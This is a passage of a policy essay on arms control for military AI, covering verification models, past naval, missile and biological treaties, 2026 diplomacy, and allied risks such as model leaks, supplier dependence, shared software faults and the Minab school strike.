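Safety ideas are also hard to trade for restraint. If A would publish the design of a shut-off circuit anyway, to protect its own ships from C's stray drones, C has no reason to give anything up for it. A could withhold the design until C agreed to restraint, but its ships would remain at risk from the drones in the meantime.

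## Agreements that limit or disclose military AI

An agreement between rivals can slow an arms race only if each can verify the other's compliance (premise R2) and the effort it frees doesn't go into other weapons (premise R3). Past treaties on warships, missiles and biological weapons offer evidence on both points, though none limited software.

### What inspectors learn by accident

A state that let inspectors go anywhere could remove other states' fear that it was secretly cheating on an arms control agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse to do this because inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the agreement. For example, someone searching a naval base for banned drones would also see where the guards stand and how many ships are fit for sea, which would help in an attack on the base.

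For an agreement to last, A must be likely enough to catch C that C doesn't cheat, but must not learn so much that it would rather attack C or out-arm it. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if we ignore the small discount for waiting from one round to the next, C won't cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance in each round that C's secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects work that hasn't yet produced it. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, and A could offer C all of it as a reward. *G* is how much better off C would be with the weapon than in an open arms race, and *k* is the cost of a round of secret work. The left side is the reward C can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what C can expect to gain.

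C could also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth λ*G* − *k* to it. If this amount plus A's potential gain from exploiting C's secrets exceeds *S*, A or C will break the agreement. In the table, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The middle column assumes that monitoring reveals no other secrets.

| Chance that secret work succeeds in a round | Chance of detection that A needs | Most that C's other secrets can be worth to A |
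|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9 |
| 10% | 22% | 7 |
| 20% | 63% | 3 |

If C can cheat faster, A has to see more of what C is doing, but the agreement can survive fewer leaks.

Coe and Vaynman's starkest example is Iraq in the 1990s. The office that had hidden Iraq's banned weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had agents in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at his palaces, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 if inspections had not threatened Saddam's security. That is a strong claim, since some American officials wanted him gone whatever weapons he had.

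Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance without revealing weapon designs. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept the same inspections of its own factories. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles limited continuous factory monitoring to one site in each country. A sensor there could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

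### Software and the "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this problem worst, considering how easily an observer can tell military versions from civilian ones and how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines one item also learns about many others.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
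|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: the "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe's data cover 24 technologies, some counted twice because the technology changed, for a total of 29 cases. Five of these are in the dead zone, and the only arms control agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no effective means of verification. This fits the theory well, but Vaynman and Volpe classified the cases themselves. Another of the five is motor vehicles, which states may never have wanted to limit very much.

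Military AI seems to belong in the dead zone. If an inspector boards one of C's rescue drones, the camera, computer and navigation software could all serve a ship-hunting drone too. The main difference is a file that tells the drone what to look for. C can show the inspector the rescue version and load the ship-hunting version the next morning. If the inspector insists on examining all of C's recognition software, A may learn how to fool C's other weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe suggest that AI could cut the time needed to convert civilian systems to military use from months to hours, which would raise λ in the model.

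Inspecting the data centre where C trains its software doesn't solve this. Uranium enriched for a bomb is physically different from reactor fuel, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and prohibited computations show no such physical difference. Fujimoto and Benz add that researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

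Vaynman and Volpe call the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable and recommend rules on behaviour instead. Under such rules, though, states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Vaynman and Volpe are probably too pessimistic about weapons that contain AI. Satellite images can't show whether a boat's software chooses its own targets, but they may show that the boat has missile tubes and no cabin for a crew. A and C could ban such boats regardless of their software, but they would also have to give up boats that a person steers by remote control.

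Politics can also matter more than technology. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between rivals. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring as a hedge, while those that expected deception take a chance on intensive verification.

### Ways of checking, and what each could detect

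The most detailed plans for verification concern large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing that states declare and looking for computing they hide. It describes six largely independent methods.

| Method | What it could detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Programs and data that differ from those declared | The chip's maker may have left a back door |
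| Devices that read the traffic between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns of some of the work | Computing that the declared work can't account for | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | False declarations and hidden sites | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
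| Interviews with staff | Stories that don't agree | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, and orders to cheat | Other states can't easily check the evidence |

The third method works like an audit. Suppose a data centre's electricity use implies 1 million hours of chip use, while C has declared training runs that need 800,000. Inspectors rerun random parts of the declared training on a computer both sides trust, to confirm that it happened, and ask C about the other 200,000 hours.

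Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the first three methods until researchers make substantial progress on them. The methods that rely on people are closer to ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also predicts that simple methods will be critical if states need verification soon. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites so that inspectors would learn less by accident.

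A bigger limitation for military AI is that Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) suggests that it is possible to detect a hidden site with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Such a site might draw about 14 megawatts. But the figure comes from a single analysis, and the paper says that active concealment needs more study. C could use a few dozen chips in an ordinary office to train a program that recognises ships. These methods might therefore detect C training a very large model to plan campaigns, but not a small one to guide a drone.

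A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require chips to be switched off if inspectors could not be confident that they were being used only for permitted work. The draft also lists devices that would let the treaty's council disable chips remotely. It allows for different methods at sites that matter to national security, but an army would still be reluctant to run its command systems on chips that an international body could turn off.

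Vaynman and Volpe propose that a "cartel" of leading states and companies make military AI easier to recognise by agreeing to give it distinctive hardware, safety procedures or digital watermarks. This could help states that want to show their restraint. But a state or company that cheated would leave out the watermark, and a state might not want its enemy to know which of its drones were armed.

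### Where the effort went under three treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited Britain and the United States to 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers and Japan to 315,000 tons, with smaller limits for France and Italy. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so countries could check compliance by spying, without inspectors. Britain began building two battleships at the end of 1922, and none of the three largest navies began another until 1937.

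The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but didn't limit their number. By April 1930, when a second treaty limited the number too, Britain and Australia had built or begun 15 cruisers with guns of about that size, Japan 12 and the United States 10. The 1922 treaty also let navies convert some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers, so it probably sped up the development of a newer technology that later mattered more than battleships.

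We can't tell how many battleships the treaty prevented. Britain was in debt, the US Congress was losing patience with the cost of the American fleet, and Japan was spending about a third of its government budget on its navy, so all three might have cut back anyway. Some of the cruisers would have existed without the treaty. Britain already had cruisers of almost 10,000 tons, and Japan was designing its first two before the treaty was signed.

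SALT I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea. It didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By the late 1970s, America's 1,054 land-based missiles carried 2,154 warheads and its 656 submarine missiles could carry about 5,100, an average of more than four per missile overall. The Soviet Union first tested missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1973. By 1990 it had fewer land-based missiles than in 1972, but they carried 6,612 warheads.

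The negotiators had considered banning multiple warheads on a single missile. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban with on-site inspections, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviets proposed a ban on production but not on testing, which would have let them catch up with American tests. Satellite images showed how many silos a country had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. R3 failed here partly because R2 did, since the superpowers limited the silos they could count and then competed by adding warheads to each missile.

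Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the move of missiles into silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together when it negotiated the companion treaty on missile defences. The United States was ahead in multiple warheads and so had less reason to give them up, which may also help explain why SALT I did not limit warheads.

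SALT I stopped the growth in launchers, but Soviet silo-building had apparently begun to slow already. The agreement did not start the growth in warheads, because the United States had been fitting multiple warheads to its missiles since 1970. Without the agreement, the superpowers might have built just as many warheads and more missiles to carry them. A limit on the number of armed drones could have a similar effect, because each side would want better software in the drones it was allowed to keep. If better software raised a drone's chance of hitting its target from 20 to 60 per cent, a fleet limited to 1,000 drones could hit three times as many targets.

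The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but did not provide for inspections. President Nixon had already ended the American programme, the largest to close around that time, in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its own programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By a common estimate, the programme eventually employed about 60,000 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted its existence in 1992.

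This was mainly a failure of R2, because the Soviets kept working on the weapons they had promised to give up. The convention may even have made that work more attractive by making rivals less likely to have such weapons. But the programme might have grown anyway, because genetic engineering was also giving Soviet scientists new ideas for weapons in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's former leaders, later wrote that Soviet officials didn't believe the Americans had stopped. Without the convention, the United States might have restarted its own programme.

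### Limits on development and limits on use

The Biological Weapons Convention tried to stop development, but many other agreements limit only what states do with a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Germany ratified it in 1929, and German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the late 1930s. A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans using or transferring them, but not building them.

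A ban on use can still slow development indirectly, because an army has less reason to pay for something it can't use. This effect is probably weak for AI. Suppose A and C agree that a person must approve every strike. Each can keep improving drones that find, identify and track ships on their own, as long as a person approves their strikes. Removing the approval step in a war might take only a software update. The agreement would make accidents less likely in peacetime but would hardly change frontier speed.

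Bans on testing can be partly verified. A military is unlikely to rely on a drone swarm it has never tried at sea, and ships and satellites can often watch sea trials. If two states banned trials in which drones chose their own targets, both would probably take longer to field such drones. They could still practise in simulators, which outsiders cannot see, and an observer of a sea trial might not be able to tell whether the drones or a distant operator had chosen the targets.

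### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The main international arrangements specific to military AI don't limit its development. The broadest is the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It calls for senior officials to oversee the riskiest uses, for thorough testing, and for the ability to switch off a system that acts in unintended ways. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

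A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced similar statements. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported the statement from The Hague in 2023. About as many supported the one from Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the summit in Spain in February 2026, support fell to 40 states, without the United States or China, even though military use of AI had grown.

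The United States and China have made more progress on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This could prevent a disaster, but it requires little change from either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine decide. Both also remain free to use AI in the systems that warn of an attack, and a president with ten minutes to decide may depend heavily on those warnings.

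In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of what they said differ. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

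Without a written text, neither government can hold the other to much. "Human involvement" could mean that an officer approves each shot, or only that an officer launches a swarm that then chooses its own targets. The second meaning would allow almost everything either country is likely to build.

### The Geneva conference

The 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes the ban on blinding lasers, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. These weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, went to a review conference in Geneva in November 2026 seeking a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A campaign group counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to Jurist.

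The conference ended early on 21 November without that mandate and instead asked a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, quotes the group's mandate as asking countries "to elaborate by consensus". States will decide only after the drafting whether the text should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the outcome.

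Sources disagree about who blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny attributes the failure to Russian objections, while Jurist attributes it to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

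These accounts are compatible because, under the consensus rule, Russia's objection was enough and the other opponents didn't need to block anything themselves. This also means we can't tell whether the United States would have vetoed a treaty mandate if Russia had accepted one.

The mandate is unlikely to slow military AI before 2028. It could speed up some projects if states want their weapons in service before any rules apply. Fujimoto and Benz note that AI may advance considerably while diplomats negotiate, so a text that describes the systems of 2026 too precisely could be out of date by the time it is finished. If the experts follow the example of the protocol on blinding lasers, even a binding agreement would restrict use but not development.

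### Incident channels and other confidence-building measures

Suppose one of A's drones mistakes C's patrol boat for a target and sinks it. C's commanders have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or the start of a war. Through an incident channel, A can tell them within minutes that the drone malfunctioned and that A has recalled the others. That could prevent a war without delaying any weapons project.

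Other confidence-building measures are also meant more to prevent dangerous incidents than to slow arms development. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, American and Soviet warships stopped aiming their guns at one another in mock attacks, and their naval officers met every year to discuss close calls, but both navies kept building ships. A similar agreement for military AI might set a minimum distance between one country's drones and another's ships, or require notice before a large autonomous exercise. The countries could check compliance with both rules by watching what the drones did, without examining the drones' software.

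Such a channel works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister, and China declined. The message also has to be believable, because a country that had attacked on purpose would also claim it was an accident. A could support its story by handing over the drone's records, but these might show C how the drone recognises ships. Inspections are hard to accept for the same reason. The two countries could agree in advance to exchange only certain records, such as the drone's route and orders but not its camera images.

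A reliable channel could even speed up fielding a little if it made an admiral willing to send a drone to sea after less testing, an effect known as risk compensation.

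## Leaks, dependence, shared faults and common testing

Pooling affects the partners' security even if premise A1 is false and pooling doesn't speed up their arms development. Each new partner gives spies another place to steal from, and an ally that relies on someone else's software is vulnerable if the supplier withdraws it. But partners can also find each other's mistakes.

### Leaks

Suppose each laboratory with a copy of a drone's recognition model has a 2 per cent chance each year of having it stolen. If A keeps copies at three laboratories, the chance of at least one theft in five years is about 26 per cent. If B then puts copies in six more laboratories, the chance rises to about 60 per cent.

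A trained model is easier to steal than most weapons because it is a file of numbers, called weights, and the thief needs no factory to use it. C could also run the stolen model on pictures of its own ships, trying thousands of paint schemes until it found one that hid them from the model. The theft would make A's drones less useful even if C never built drones of its own.

In 2016 an intruder took about 30 gigabytes of sensitive but unclassified data from an Australian aerospace firm with around 50 employees. The data covered the F-35 combat aircraft and the P-8, the patrol aircraft on which the AUKUS partners later tried their submarine-detection algorithms. Mitchell Clarke, an Australian government cyber-security official, said in 2017 that one person ran the firm's IT and that some of its systems still had passwords such as "admin" and "guest".

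A much more damaging leak came from the atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, went to Los Alamos with the British mission and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Americans had taken Britain's word that it had vetted Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied the design. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed information about the bomb to the Soviets, so excluding the British would not have protected the secret.

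Skills can leak too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites reports that people linked to Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, before those reports appeared. According to the paper, only human skill has spread this way so far, not knowledge of AI.

Partners can reduce the risk by keeping fewer copies. If A holds its model at one laboratory and lets B use it over a secure network, the five-year risk in the example falls to about 10 per cent. This arrangement suits headquarters software better than drones, which must carry their models on board to keep working when jammed, and which C can recover from the sea. Under this arrangement, B can use the model only for as long as A allows.

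### Dependence

ICDS (2026), a study from the International Centre for Defence and Security in Estonia, describes the United States as dominant in both the military use of AI and the AI industry, while European NATO members have adopted military AI unevenly. It recommends that Europeans become able to use AI in defence without the United States. They would especially need advanced models to coordinate physical attacks with other measures across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

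Having their own models would not be enough to make European armed forces independent of American companies. They also rely on these companies for large-scale cloud computing, according to The National's *Europe warned of gaping defence holes when US departs* (2025). ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* warns of a new dependence on American command software. Such software is attractive because it can give a small army a picture of the battlefield that once required fleets of expensive aircraft and satellites.

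The United States suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine in October 2026, cutting off early warnings of ballistic missiles among other support, according to *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026). Ukraine had as many interceptors as before, but its crews had less time to use them. Stewart (2026), in *A European Way of War Without the United States*, expects a similar effect if the United States leaves NATO, with the alliance losing less in the size of its forces than in how well they are integrated.

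Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that people in Westminster worry about an American "kill switch". Software that runs on a supplier's cloud could stop at once. A copy on the customer's own computers would keep working, but the supplier could make it less effective without a kill switch by withholding updates. If a program finds 80 per cent of enemy vehicles, and changes in the enemy's disguises reduce that rate by a twentieth each month, it would find only 43 per cent after a year without updates.

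The main protection is being able to change suppliers. The Pentagon did this after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's safeguards for military AI. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's models with no operational impact. Sankar has an interest in saying so, because Palantir sells the ability to switch models. The replacements came from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Maven was still using Anthropic's Claude when the war with Iran began at the end of February, so the switch took less than eight months.

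The Pentagon's experience is only partly reassuring for Europe. The Pentagon replaced one American company's models with those of others but kept Maven. A European army cut off from American technology would also have to replace the platform that connects the models to its sensors, files and weapons.

ICDS wants Europe to build its own entire AI ecosystem and to deploy military AI faster. Europe would then arm faster partly because it doubts an ally, but Russian planners might see only more European weapons. Depending on an ally can therefore increase security competition even when no rival has done anything new.

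### One fault in many forces

Suppose each new disguise that C tries has a 10 per cent chance of fooling a recognition model. If A and B have separate models that fail independently, a disguise has a 19 per cent chance of fooling at least one navy and a 1 per cent chance of fooling both. If they share a model, it has a 10 per cent chance of fooling both. Sharing therefore lowers the chance that a disguise works at all, but makes it ten times as likely to fool both navies at once, when neither can warn the other. Separate models trained on similar pictures would fall somewhere in between.

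Allies have already dealt with a shared fault in aircraft. In October 2018, after a crash in South Carolina, the United States and its partners suspended F-35 flights while they checked the engines for a faulty fuel tube. A fault can spread much faster through software. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although it withdrew the update after 78 minutes.

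Allies can contain such faults by installing each update in one force first while the others keep running the old version. The forces that wait are then a few weeks behind, which could matter in a war where the enemy changes tactics every month.

### The Minab school strike

Engineers traced the fuel tube and the bad update quickly. Responsibility for an error in AI-assisted targeting is harder to assign.

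On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. A July letter from US lawmakers, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), said the strike had reportedly killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, and NATO had bought its own version a year earlier. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said Maven identified priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

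Part of the error was years old. The United States had listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noted changes at the site in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

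Other accounts blame decisions made closer to the strike. Sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, which officials ignored for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blames people. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg, an unreleased Pentagon review lists overreliance on AI as a cause, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts.

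Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven could have worked as designed, as Palantir says, and staff could still have relied on it too much, as the investigators say. Sankar denies that AI picks the targets. He says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a drop from four hours of work per strike to about 14 seconds.

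Nobody can compare old and new satellite images of a building in 14 seconds, though other staff may check targets at another stage. The extra hours might not have saved the school, since Semafor points out that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

The Pentagon's report might settle some of this. In July the lawmakers asked for a complete and unredacted copy. In October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said the report had been nearly finished for months and would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

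Without those findings, allies who use Maven don't know what to fix. An ally with its own target files may have nothing to repair if the problem was the American database, but if the problem was speed, every user has it. Allies could agree to buy a system only if the seller shares accident findings, just as rivals might use an incident channel to explain a malfunction.

### Testing together

Suppose a fault makes a drone attack the wrong boat once in every 200 runs. A navy that carries out 300 test runs has a 22 per cent chance of missing it. If three navies each do 300 runs and pool the results, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Pooling helps even more with a fault that appears only among sea ice, because a navy testing in the tropics would miss it however many runs it did.

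This works only if the partners test the same version and record failures in the same way. Common standards also help in combat. If A's drone gives a 90 per cent probability that a boat is hostile, B's captain needs to know whether such estimates are right nine times out of ten or only seven.

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for using AI responsibly, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In 2022 it created a Data and AI Review Board, which began work on a certification standard in early 2023 and planned to finish it that year. NATO doesn't seem to have published a list of systems the board has approved or rejected, so outsiders can't tell whether the board's work has changed any weapon. The EU is developing its own testing framework, and GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that it could diverge from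 NATO's.

Cole and Wilkinson want Britain to make testing mandatory and to be open about how it introduces military AI. They note that Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and argue that spending it quickly without safeguards could make the country less secure. American systems will be hard to test if suppliers don't let Britain see inside them, but Britain could still show the systems images and count their mistakes. Ukraine's battlefield images could be useful for this even if Britain never trains a model on them, provided that Ukraine agrees and the suppliers don't see the test images in advance.

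A partner can also object to a particular strike. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, France blocked some targets. In later coalitions, officers called red-card holders could keep their own country's forces out of a strike. AI makes this check harder. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and an officer needs ten minutes to review each, a country needs 21 officers working eight-hour shifts to review them all.

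### The strictest partner or the loosest

Suppose country A will accept at most three weeks of testing for each update and country B wants ten. If a testing standard needs both countries' consent and the alternative is no standard, they will probably settle on about three weeks, since B prefers that to nothing.

A market can have the opposite effect. If B refuses to buy anything with less than ten weeks of testing, and the manufacturer wants to sell both countries the same product, A gets the better-tested version too. But this is less likely for software, because a manufacturer can cheaply offer two versions with different settings.

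Allies can also keep separate standards. Most NATO members joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States did not. The treaty allows its members to fight alongside countries that may use the weapons. Allies with strict rules can loosen them when they feel threatened. Lithuania left the treaty in 2025, citing the danger from Russia.

Standards for military AI seem to be getting looser. ICDS says that the second Trump administration has set aside many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy to compete with China. Europeans had assumed that the American weapons they bought would comply with NATO's shared principles. Even if NATO leaves those principles unchanged, its members can buy systems that follow American practice instead.

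A strict ally can still set tighter rules for its own forces, such as requiring two people to approve each strike. It has more influence over others when it supplies something scarce, as Ukraine does with its data. But in a joint operation, its own rules may not be enough to prevent mistakes. British or German officers, for example, can follow all their own procedures and still sink a fishing boat because an ally's poorly tested drone misidentified it as a warship.

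### Does autonomy make wars cheaper to start?

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that replacing soldiers with machines makes starting a war politically easier. They expect more small clashes between equally strong countries, and these could grow into larger wars. They also expect a strong country to face less opposition at home when it attacks a weak one. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the paper recommends banning the use of autonomous weapons without human involvement, agreeing on definitions of levels of autonomy, and being more open about what the weapons can do.

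For example, suppose A's government values a disputed island at 100 and thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of taking it. The expected gain is 60, so if the deaths of its soldiers would do it political damage of 70, it does not attack. If drones cut that damage to 30, attacking becomes worthwhile. But if the defender also gets drones, and they cut A's chance of success to 25 per cent, the expected gain falls to 25 and A again does not attack. The argument therefore depends on autonomous weapons not helping defenders too much.

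There is some evidence on each side. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a count of 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in data going back to 1946. But the count includes civil wars, and few of the 61 can have started because of autonomous weapons. The United States began its war on Iran from the air, with AI helping to choose targets. But long before AI, missiles let attackers strike without risking their own lives, and the war might have started without AI.

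The war in Ukraine is evidence against the argument, or at least its first step. Both armies use huge numbers of drones, yet soldiers are still dying in large numbers, and drones have made advancing more dangerous. But humans still operate most of these drones. Cole and Wilkinson cite a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 as reportedly the first documented case in the war of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. If that is right, there has been little time to see whether fully autonomous weapons make governments more willing to fight.

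Even if AI reduces the burden of war for the attacker, it may not reduce harm to civilians. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American military AI reduced harm in Somalia, and reports that civilian harm increased after its introduction. Such harm might not discourage a government, because the victims don't vote in its elections.

An older incident suggests that removing the crew can make one side more willing to shoot down an aircraft and the other less willing to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a nearby P-8 with 35 people on board. President Trump then called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed 150 people, and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been in the drone.
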